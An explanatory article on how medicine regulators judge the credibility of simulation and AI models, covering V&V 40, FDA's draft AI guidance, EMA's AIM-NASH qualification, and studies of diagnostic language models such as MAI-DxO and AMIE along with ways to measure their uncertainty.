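Before the MASAI trial began, its researchers decided how many extra interval cancers they would accept from AI-supported screening. Medicine regulators need similar standards for models that range from simulations of hip implants to tools that decide which patients can go home. Their approach, which comes from engineering, is to require more evidence when a decision depends more on the model and when a wrong decision would do more harm.

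### The V&V 40 standard

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for judging computer simulations of medical devices. Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, describe its steps:

1. State the question of interest, such as whether an implant is strong enough.
2. Define the context of use, which is the model's role in answering that question alongside any other evidence.
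3. Rate the model's influence, meaning how much it contributes to the decision compared with the other evidence.
4. Rate the decision consequence, meaning how serious the outcome could be if the decision is wrong.
5. Combine the two ratings into the model risk.
6. Set credibility goals that match the risk.
7. Carry out verification and validation, and judge whether the results are good enough for the context of use.

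Suppose a company makes a hip implant in ten sizes and has to show that none of them will break. If it tests all ten in a laboratory and uses a simulation only to explain the results, the model has little influence. If it uses the simulation to find the weakest size and tests only that one, the model has more influence. If it relies on the simulation alone, the model has the most. The consequence of a mistake is the same in all three cases, because a broken implant means another operation. But the model risk rises with the influence, and so does the evidence the company needs to show that the model is credible.

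The credibility goals can be stricter for riskier uses. For a low-risk use, the company might compare its program's results with those of an already verified program. For a high-risk use, it could run the order-of-accuracy test. Viceconti and colleagues warn that a more complex model isn't necessarily more credible, because it usually needs more parameters, some of which may be very uncertain.

The company also has to judge how relevant its validation is to the context of use, which V&V 40 calls applicability. For example, a simulation may predict how bone changes around an implant in patients, while engineers can validate it only against strains measured in a synthetic bone in a laboratory. As with the bowling ball that could be dropped from only 60 metres, someone has to decide how much a good test result supports a prediction for conditions that weren't tested.

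In *Scientific and regulatory evaluation of mechanistic in silico drug and disease models* (2021), Musuamba, Skottheim Rusten and colleagues adapted this approach to simulations of drugs and diseases. They note that European drug regulators usually speak of "qualifying" a model for a particular context of use, while device makers speak of verification and validation. One reason they give is that the physical laws behind a device are better defined than the many factors in a decision about a drug.

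### FDA's seven steps for AI

In January 2025 FDA proposed a similar process for AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) credits V&V 40 for the ideas behind its first three steps:

1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk, from the model's influence and the decision consequence.
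4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The process doesn't apply to AI that companies use to discover drugs, or to save time on work that doesn't affect patients' safety, a drug's quality or the reliability of a study.

The FDA illustrates the first three steps with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in the earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. Those trials showed that some participants were at low risk. The company now wants an AI model to identify such people from their baseline characteristics and laboratory results, so they can go home. Drug B comes in vials, and the manufacturer wants an AI system to check from images that each vial contains the right volume.

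| | Drug A: monitoring | Drug B: vials |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which participants are at low risk and don't need to stay in hospital? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample from every batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High, because a participant could have the reaction away from proper treatment | High, because the wrong volume could lead to medication errors |
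| Model risk | High | Medium |

The consequences are high in both cases, and the vial system is less risky only because of the independent measurements. A company can therefore reduce the evidence it needs about a model by collecting other evidence for the decision.

FDA's examples stop at step 3, because the right tests depend on the details of each drug. For step 7, FDA says that a company whose model is not credible enough can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test the model more rigorously or add training data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, or change the type of model. Otherwise, it has to revise or give up the proposed use. For Drug A, the company might add a blood test a few hours after the dose, or give participants at home a device that monitors their heart.

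### What takes the place of verification

V&V 40 was written for physics-based models, and FDA took from it only the ideas about the question, the context of use and the risk. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024), written by a team that includes several FDA scientists, explains that equation-based and data-based models need different evaluation techniques. An ASME subcommittee and a group of researchers in computer-simulated medicine have both worked on rules for machine-learning models, but regulators have meanwhile had to decide for themselves what to ask for.

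In step 4, FDA asks companies to describe the model's design, how they trained it, where the data came from and how people labelled them. Companies should test the finished model on independent data, for example from a different clinical trial or health system, and report every performance measure with a confidence interval. They should also explain how they estimated the uncertainty of the predictions. If a person will work with the model, the test should measure how well the two perform together. These requirements would have exposed some of the problems with Epic's sepsis alarm, whose developer had treated the time when clinicians intervened as the onset of sepsis.

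The draft mentions code verification only as quality control, to check that the code has no errors and the calculations are accurate. It has no equivalent of the order-of-accuracy test, so nearly all the evidence that the model works has to come from validation. If the test data don't resemble the patients in the new study, the company has no verified physical law to rely on instead.

The guidance still appears to be a draft. FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* lists the January 2025 version alongside principles for good AI practice from January 2026. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. Even a final version would be a recommendation, and companies could use another approach that satisfies the law.

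### AIM-NASH: a tool for reading liver biopsies

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has published the evidence behind one such decision in detail. AIM-NASH, made by the US company PathAI, helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials of drugs for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. An EMA committee qualified the tool for these trials in February 2025, in the agency's first opinion qualifying an AI-based method. The US Food and Drug Administration qualified it that December as its first AI tool for drug development (FDA, 2025).

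Pathologists give each biopsy four scores: 0 to 3 for fat, 0 to 3 for inflammation, 0 to 2 for "ballooning" (swollen, damaged liver cells) and 0 to 4 for fibrosis (scarring). Researchers use these scores to decide who can join a trial and whether the drug has worked, but pathologists often disagree about them.

Such disagreement can hide a drug's effect. Suppose the liver really improves in 30% of patients on a drug and 10% on a placebo, but the readers misclassify one patient in five at random. The trial would record improvement in 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38% of patients on the drug and 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26% on the placebo. The difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, and the trial needs about four times as many patients to detect it as reliably.

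AIM-NASH uses one neural network to mark features such as fat and scar tissue on a scanned slide, and a second to turn the pattern of those features into scores. Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool* (2025) reports that the training data included more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists on over 5,000 biopsies from nine clinical trials.

EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) limits the context of use to one central pathologist using the tool as an aid in phase 2 and phase 3 trials of MASH drugs, to select patients and measure results. The pathologist must check that the sample is good enough and accept or reject each of the four scores. The slides must be scanned with an Aperio AT2.

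### The evidence for AIM-NASH

PathAI's first tests, which it called "verification", checked that the model met preset targets on held-out slides and still worked when connected to the software pathologists use. As engineers use the terms, the test on held-out slides is closer to a limited form of validation. The company then locked the model so that nobody could change it during the later studies.

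The most important study included 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials. Six pathologists scored them with the tool's help, and eight others scored them without it. The reference was the score of two expert pathologists, with a third to settle disagreements. PathAI measured agreement with weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average difference between scores / average difference expected by chance)

If two readers differ by 0.4 grades on average, and pairing their scores at random would give a difference of 1 grade, kappa is 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

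| Feature | Kappa with AIM-NASH | Kappa without it | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) |
| Inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |
| Fibrosis | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) |

Before the study, PathAI set a margin of 0.1, meaning the tool would pass if the whole confidence interval for each feature lay above −0.1. It passed easily. Pathologists using the tool were clearly better at scoring inflammation and ballooning, the features they find hardest, but it made almost no difference for fat and fibrosis. The tool was still no worse than manual scoring when PathAI filled in the missing scores in the way least favourable to the tool.

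The margin is stricter for some features than for others, though. Pathologists working alone reached a kappa of about 0.3 for inflammation, so the margin would have allowed a true kappa of 0.2 with the tool, a loss of a third of their agreement beyond chance. For fat, it allows a loss of only about 15%. This didn't affect the decision, because the tool improved the scores for inflammation, but it could matter for a tool that only just passes.

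EMA also questioned whether individual pathologists were the right comparison, since trials commonly use a panel. In a further analysis, pathologists with AIM-NASH did slightly worse than a consensus of several pathologists without it, but the difference was within the margin. The opinion supports using one pathologist with the tool where a trial would otherwise need several, but it doesn't show that the tool is better than a panel.

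The value of kappa depends on which formula researchers use. EMA cites a study in which two panels scored fibrosis in the same 100 biopsies. Kappa was 0.71 with the formula above, but 0.82 with a version that squares the differences. If a regulator set a minimum of 0.75 without specifying the formula, the same scores could pass or fail.

The tool is also more consistent than pathologists. EMA's *DRAFT Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2024) reports that when different sites scanned the same slides, AIM-NASH gave the same score 85–91% of the time, depending on the feature. Two pathologists agreed on only 45–70% of slides. This comparison favours the software, because it tests one program against itself but different people against each other. A program can also be consistent without being accurate, for example by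 giving every biopsy a score of 2.

### Where the evidence fell short

AIM-NASH missed some of its targets. PathAI wanted to show that agreement between sites was above 85%, but could do so only for ballooning. It also tested the coloured areas that the software displays to help pathologists find each feature. For ballooning, pathologists judged that these areas showed enough of the feature in 87% of cases (confidence interval 83% to 91%). The lower end of the interval had to be above 85%, so EMA concluded that the study had formally failed.

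EMA accepted the tool even though it missed its target. One of the three pathologists had counted a group of cells as ballooned when the other two and the software had not, and ballooning is known to be hard to judge. The coloured areas are also only an aid for someone who looks at the slide as well. These are sensible reasons, but the company gave them after seeing the result, and it is easier to excuse a failure afterwards than to justify a lower target beforehand.

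The main study also included few mild cases. About 1% of the biopsies had no inflammation and about 1% had no fibrosis, so the tool's accuracy for such livers is uncertain. PathAI replied that MASH trials mostly enrol patients with more advanced disease. EMA accepted this for biopsies taken after treatment but said it was less convincing for screening, when a trial has to identify patients to exclude.

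The model's influence depends on how often pathologists overrule it. In the main study, they followed the rejection procedure if they disagreed with a score by two grades or more. A one-grade difference could therefore stand, although many MASH trials count an improvement of one fibrosis stage as a success. So the software may have more influence on a trial's result than the word "aid" suggests. PathAI was right to address this by testing the pathologists and the software together, because the measured agreement then includes the effect of scores that pathologists should have rejected.

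### What happens when the model changes

The European opinion covers only the fixed version of AIM-NASH. A major change, such as adding a lot of new training data, might require the developer to have the tool qualified again. EMA has no simpler procedure for updating a qualification. If the developer makes minor changes, each drug company that used the tool has to document them when it applies to sell its drug.

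This keeps the evidence relevant to the version in use but slows improvement. Under a rule like EMA's, clinics using the breast-screening software from MASAI would have to wait for new evidence before switching to its successor, even though the successor ranks examinations better overall. The wait also protects patients, because an update can do worse in some cases, as this one did.

FDA's draft allows more flexibility for models that companies use over a long period, especially in manufacturing. A company should monitor the model's performance, decide in advance what would trigger a new test, and repeat some of the seven steps if a change has a large enough effect. It can also ask FDA to agree on which changes it may make without submitting them first. For the vial system, the agreed plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model for a new camera if the retrained model still detects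 a stated share of underfilled vials in a fixed set of test images. FDA has separate guidance on such plans, known as predetermined change control plans, for devices.

An agreed plan works well for changes the company can foresee and test. It is harder to apply to models that keep learning while in use, which FDA calls "self-evolving", because the company doesn't choose when or how they change. Frequent monitoring can detect a decline, but only after the model has begun to make worse decisions.

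### Generative AI devices

Generative AI, which produces text or images in response to a request, makes these problems harder. A device maker may build its product on another company's foundation model (a large general-purpose model), and that company may update the model. The model can also give different answers to the same question. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

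In August 2026 FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on how it might regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The paper "does not represent draft or final guidance", according to FDA's web page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It contains 26 questions for the public (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). Formal guidance could still be several steps away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026).

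The paper rates risk on one scale for how independently the device acts, from providing information to taking action by itself, and on another for the consequence of relying on a wrong output. This resembles V&V 40's combination of influence and consequence, but independence is not the same as influence. Software that only tells a patient that a mole is probably harmless takes no action, but if the patient has no other advice and decides not to see a doctor, it has as much influence as the AI model for Drug A.

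FDA is considering an approach to testing before approval that is "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed" (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A device would first take benchmark tests and then have its performance confirmed in clinical use, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*. Monitoring after approval might have to cover both the foundation model and the device maker's own model. The developer of a foundation model could also file a description of it with FDA. This would not authorise any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

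The comparison with doctors is imperfect because AI models have less predictable gaps. A doctor who answers hard questions correctly can usually handle easier ones, so an exam needs to test only a small part of what the doctor knows. A model's good score on one set of cases is weaker evidence of how it will do on others. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, makes a related objection in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It wants FDA to test the specific tasks a device will perform instead of its general "competency".

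The Chamber supports the two scales but says they give companies and reviewers no consistent way to place a device on either one. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, and for FDA to count the harm of sending people to a doctor unnecessarily as well as the harm of failing to send them. It also worries that a small change in a device's rating could greatly change what the company has to do. Its members would benefit from lighter rules, but clearer criteria would also help patients' groups and researchers challenge a rating that is too low. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, has also called for oversight based on risk that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation.

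### A justified standard but no pass mark

V&V 40 and FDA's draft both require a company to justify its standard of evidence, but neither sets a number that a model has to reach. FDA says the criteria should be stricter for high-risk models, but not by how much. Two companies with similar models could therefore propose different standards, and two reviewers could disagree about which is acceptable. Coveney and Highfield say predictions must "pass" VVUQ, but they don't give a threshold for passing either.

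Setting the same threshold for every model would not fix this. Detecting 95% of cases might be excellent for a tool that helps select patients for a trial, but far too low for a model used to decide who can go home, if a missed case could mean a fatal reaction. As the liver biopsy example showed, even a single threshold for one tool can be strict for some outputs and lenient for others.

A company can still work out a pass mark for a particular use. Suppose the reaction to Drug A kills 20% of those who have it at home but only 2% of those in hospital, and that the company and FDA agree to tolerate at most one extra death for every 10,000 participants sent home. Each reaction at home adds 0.18 deaths on average, so the highest acceptable rate of reactions among participants whom the model rates as low-risk is

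(1 / 10,000) / 0.18 = about 1 in 1,800

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below this level, the company would need about 5,400 independent low-risk cases with no reactions, a number that few drug trials reach.

Now suppose the company gives participants an emergency treatment to take home, which cuts the death rate from reactions at home from 20% to 5%. Each reaction at home then adds only 0.03 deaths on average. The acceptable rate rises to 1 in 300, and about 900 cases without a reaction would be enough. The same AI model needs a sixth of the evidence because its mistakes do less harm. The company would also have to show that the emergency treatment works as well as it assumes.

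The calculation depends on the tolerance of one death in 10,000, which is a judgement about acceptable harm and can't be derived from testing the model. FDA could make its decisions more consistent by publishing the tolerances it accepts for common uses, even if companies could argue for different ones. This would be harder for tools such as AIM-NASH, because a 0.1 change in kappa is hard to convert into harm to patients. In such cases, published opinions like EMA's can still serve as precedents, because they show the next developer which margin the regulator accepted, which targets the tool missed and why the regulator approved it anyway.

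## Language models that diagnose patients

A large language model can interview a patient, suggest tests and name a disease, which makes it the kind of product that FDA's discussion paper on generative devices covers. Unlike a sepsis alarm, which gives a number that a hospital can compare with a threshold, it answers in words, which have no error bar in the usual sense. The same model can also give a different diagnosis when someone asks again.

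Microsoft tested one such system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in a study that *Science* published in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for physicians.

### Questioning a simulated patient

Most medical AI models examine all of a patient's symptoms, scans and test results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to find out the rest. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe an earlier version of the study, which turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters. A separate language model, called the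 Gatekeeper, has the full case file and stands in for the patient and the laboratory. Each encounter has five steps:

1. MAI-DxO reads the opening summary.
2. It asks about the patient's history and examination, or orders specific tests.
3. The Gatekeeper gives only the findings requested, and turns down vague requests.
4. MAI-DxO updates its list of possible diseases and returns to step 2, or commits to one diagnosis.
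5. Another language model, the Judge, compares that diagnosis with the published one on a scale of 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the treatment would be largely the same.

In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays all five doctors on a panel. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities, the second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth argues for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for mistakes.

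In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. With the panel, the system considered poisons a patient could find in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

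The published cases don't contain a result for every test someone might order. At first the Gatekeeper returned "not available" for the missing results, which revealed which tests were irrelevant, so Nori and colleagues had it invent results that fit the rest of the case. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged eight as possible problems and found none that revealed the diagnosis. The Judge's marks matched doctors' marks on 107 of 112 diagnoses. The doctors thought it was too strict on four of the other five, so lenient marking is unlikely to explain the high scores.

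### Comparison with general physicians

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard (*New England Journal of Medicine*) | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians who scored 36% could use textbooks and internet searches. Physicians without these resources scored 22%, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). Reference materials therefore closed about a quarter of the gap. In the earlier version of the study, Nori and colleagues barred 21 physicians from searching because the answers are online. Those physicians spent about 12 minutes on each case and averaged 20%, and the best scored 41%.

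All the doctors were generalists working alone. Hospitals usually refer patients like these to specialists or discuss them in teams, and Nori and colleagues concede that nobody could expect one doctor to master such a range of diseases. The 83% therefore shows that the system outperforms a single generalist on rare and confusing diseases, but not that it outperforms a hospital.

Figures in a Ukrainian report show that much of the accuracy comes from the underlying language model (Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*).

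| Underlying model | Cases | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Very hard | 46% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | Very hard | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | Very hard | 72% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | Emergency | 85% | 85% |

The panel helped GPT-5 mainly by cutting the estimated cost per case by about $3,000, from $8,400. GPT-5.5 is newer, yet it did worse than GPT-5 without the panel. A hospital therefore can't assume that switching to a newer underlying model will improve its diagnoses, and would have to test the system again.

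### What simulated cases leave out

The study validates the system in a limited sense, by comparing its answers with diagnoses that doctors had established independently. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 most recent cases hidden until they had finished designing the system. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did as well on them as on the others, so it had probably not just memorised the answers. The test is also more realistic than a multiple-choice exam, because the system has to decide what to ask.

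But every patient in the hard cases has a serious disease. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that without healthy patients they couldn't measure how often the system diagnoses a disease that isn't there. As with the sepsis alarm, even a low rate of such errors could make most of its diagnoses of a rare disease wrong.

The Gatekeeper also answers in clinical language and never forgets a symptom, unlike many real patients. The test results it invents always fit the case, whereas a real laboratory sometimes returns a misleading one. Tests in the simulation cause no pain or delay, and a wrong diagnosis harms nobody. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes.

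### Studies with real patients

Google has tested its system, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), in a clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients in Boston chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. A doctor watched each chat and could stop it. The clinic's doctors received the transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. Eight weeks after the appointment, researchers looked up the final diagnosis in the patient's record. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among the top three in 75%. Independent assessors, who didn't know which answers came from AMIE, found its diagnoses about as good as the clinic doctors'. They rated the doctors' treatment plans as more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's.

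The 90% may be somewhat too high, because the clinic's doctors could read AMIE's list before making their own diagnosis. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems. *The Lancet* published it in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the supervising doctors never had to stop a chat for safety reasons, but corrected or added to as many as six chats. With no stops in 98 chats, the true rate of safety stops could still be about 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better because of AMIE.

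Researchers have also tested o1, an OpenAI language model from 2024, on the records of real emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. According to R&D World, these figures are from check-in, when little information was available, and the model's lead was smaller later in the visit.

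A language model that diagnoses well on its own may help its users less than expected. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes a randomised study in which 1,298 members of the public assessed ten medical scenarios. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%. In a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for diagnosis, doctors diagnosed rheumatic diseases faster with the tool but no more accurately (MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?*, 2026).

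Trials that measure patients' health can be shorter than MASAI, which had to wait two years for interval cancers. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned clinical officers at 16 Kenyan facilities to use electronic records with or without a language model's help. Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, and they enrolled 9,691 patients in under three months.

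Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where AMIE's trial took place. Patients who agree will talk to MAI-DxO while receiving their usual care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. This will test the system on ordinary patients, but it won't measure what happens when doctors follow its advice.

### Why a diagnosis has no error bar

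A temperature forecast can be given as 20 degrees, plus or minus 3, but a diagnosis can't have that kind of margin because diagnoses don't lie on a numerical scale. The possible errors also differ in how dangerous they are. Acid reflux and a heart attack can both cause chest pain, but mistaking a heart attack for reflux is far more dangerous than the reverse.

Another problem is that a language model's most probable answer may not give its most probable diagnosis, because the same diagnosis can be worded in different ways. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Suppose the probabilities are 40% for "acid reflux", 35% for "heart attack" and 25% for "myocardial infarction". "Acid reflux" is the most probable answer, but the other two mean the same thing, so the most probable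 diagnosis is a heart attack, at 60%.

The closest equivalent of an interval is a list of possible diagnoses, which doctors call a differential diagnosis. AMIE's 90% is the coverage of such a list, and conformal prediction can set the list's length to reach a chosen coverage for similar patients. But HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis and worse at listing the alternatives.

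### Asking a model how sure it is

The simplest way to estimate uncertainty is to ask the model for a percentage. MAI-DxO does something similar, with its panel committing to a diagnosis once its certainty passes a threshold. This works only if the percentages are calibrated, meaning they match how often the diagnoses are right.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 models on 1,965 exam questions. On average, the models were only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. A doctor could hardly have used these confidence scores to decide which answers to check. The models are now old, and newer ones may be better calibrated, but a hospital would need to measure calibration on its own patients.

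### Grouping answers by meaning

Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and see how often the answers agree. Comparing the exact words would exaggerate the disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers that mean the same thing and calculate the entropy of the groups:

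entropy = −Σ p ln(p)

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose a model gives ten answers about a patient with chest pain.

| Meaning | Answers | p | −p ln(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Heart attack | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Gallstones | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.80 |

The entropy, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0.80 nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same, and 1.10 if the three diagnoses were equally common. If all ten answers were worded differently and nobody grouped them by meaning, it would be 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

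The result depends on which answers count as having the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues group two answers together if each implies the other, which a language model can check. By that rule, "bacterial endocarditis" and "infective endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus*" belong in separate groups, because the second implies the first but not the reverse. Nori and colleagues use this pair as an example of two diagnoses that can lead to the same treatment. Splitting a group of seven answers into four and three would raise the entropy from 0.80 to 1.28, although the doctor's decision would be the same. Grouping diagnoses by the treatment they call for makes more sense for medical use.

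Entropy also doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. It would still be 0.80 if seven answers were tension headache, two were migraine and one was eye strain, where a mistake would matter much less. For the patient with chest pain, the two heart attack answers are a good reason to order a test, even though most answers were reflux.

### Consistent but wrong

Repeated answers come from the same model, so they can all contain the same mistake. If a model has learned an outdated rule about a drug, it may apply that rule all ten times, which gives an entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects arbitrary errors but not systematic ones like this.

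Suppose a model gives consistent answers in 80 of 100 cases and is right in 72 of them. In the other 20 cases its answers vary, and its most common answer is right in eight. Overall it is right 80% of the time. If doctors use only its consistent answers, 90% of the diagnoses they use are right. The eight wrong diagnoses among these look the same as the 72 correct ones, and asking the model a hundred times instead of ten would not reveal them. Doctors can find such errors only by comparing the answers with something independent, such as a test result or the patient's later course.

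The panel in MAI-DxO reduces one kind of consistent error because one of its five doctor roles is to argue against the leading diagnosis. But the same language model plays all five roles, so no role adds knowledge that the others lack.

### Declining to answer

A model can flag a case as uncertain and leave it to a doctor. How sure it should be before answering depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and declining scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Most exams don't deduct points for wrong answers, so guessing can only help the score. Developers who train or choose models by such scores therefore encourage guessing.

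Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models guess on hard factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answers wrongly divided by the number it doesn't answer correctly. The firm published the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the others in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

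| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, so both have an ordinary accuracy score of 60%. A model with a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 times, so 72% of the answers it gives are right. A model with a rate of 4% gives about two wrong answers and declines 38 times, so 97% of the answers it gives are right.

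A low rate isn't enough to make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. These questions also test factual knowledge, so the ranking could differ for diagnoses.

### Why the same question can get different answers

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, which is why the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so the answer should be the same every time, but in practice it often varies.

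The cause is rounding. As the ACAS Xu proofs showed, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. A company's servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order of the additions. If two tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny change can reverse their ranking. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the two answers can be completely different from that point on.

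Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one model the same prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. Its *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes how to fix this by making the order of additions in the model's calculations independent of the number of requests processed together. With the fix, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. A hospital that needs repeatable results must also keep using the same version of the model, because an update can change any answer.

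Repeatability lets an investigator reproduce the answer that a doctor saw, but it doesn't make the answer more likely to be right, and it can hide uncertainty. If a model assigns almost equal probability to reflux and a heart attack, it still gives the same diagnosis every time at a temperature of zero. Anyone who wants to measure the entropy of its answers has to sample them at a temperature above zero.

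A repeatable model can still change its answer when someone rewords the question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question. If the models had missed the same questions every time, the average would have stayed near 97%. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of five independent tries would get all five right 86% of the time.

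The figures don't apply to a text interview with a patient, because the questions weren't medical and 73% of the errors came from misreading images. But they show that running each case only once can make a model look more reliable than it is. A hospital could check a diagnostic system's reliability by giving it the same case several times, with the symptoms in a different order or in a patient's own words.

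### When the prompt lacks the answer

Some questions have no reliable answer because the prompt doesn't contain enough information. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for each type of task:

ceiling = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of the correct answer before anyone reads the prompt, and H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains afterwards. Suppose half of a clinic's patients with a certain complaint have disease A and half have disease B, so the entropy is 0.69. The prompt describes a symptom that makes one disease 80% likely, which reduces the entropy to 0.50. The ceiling is (0.69 − 0.50) / 0.69, or about 28%. Accuracy can exceed this ceiling, since a model that always chose the more likely disease would be right 80% of the time.

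No model can exceed the ceiling, because processing a prompt can't add information about the patient that the prompt doesn't contain. Training teaches a model what symptoms usually mean, but not which disease this patient has. This limit would remain even if computing were free, so it is separate from Coveney and Succi's argument that scaling is too expensive.

Majumdar also argues that longer answers are less reliable, because each error affects the text that follows. If each of 1,000 steps had a 0.1% chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one would be 63%. He states his formal result with a maximum error rate, but it needs a minimum. A model that checks its work can also correct some mistakes. His argument is a reasonable warning about long diagnostic interviews, but it doesn't set a firm limit.

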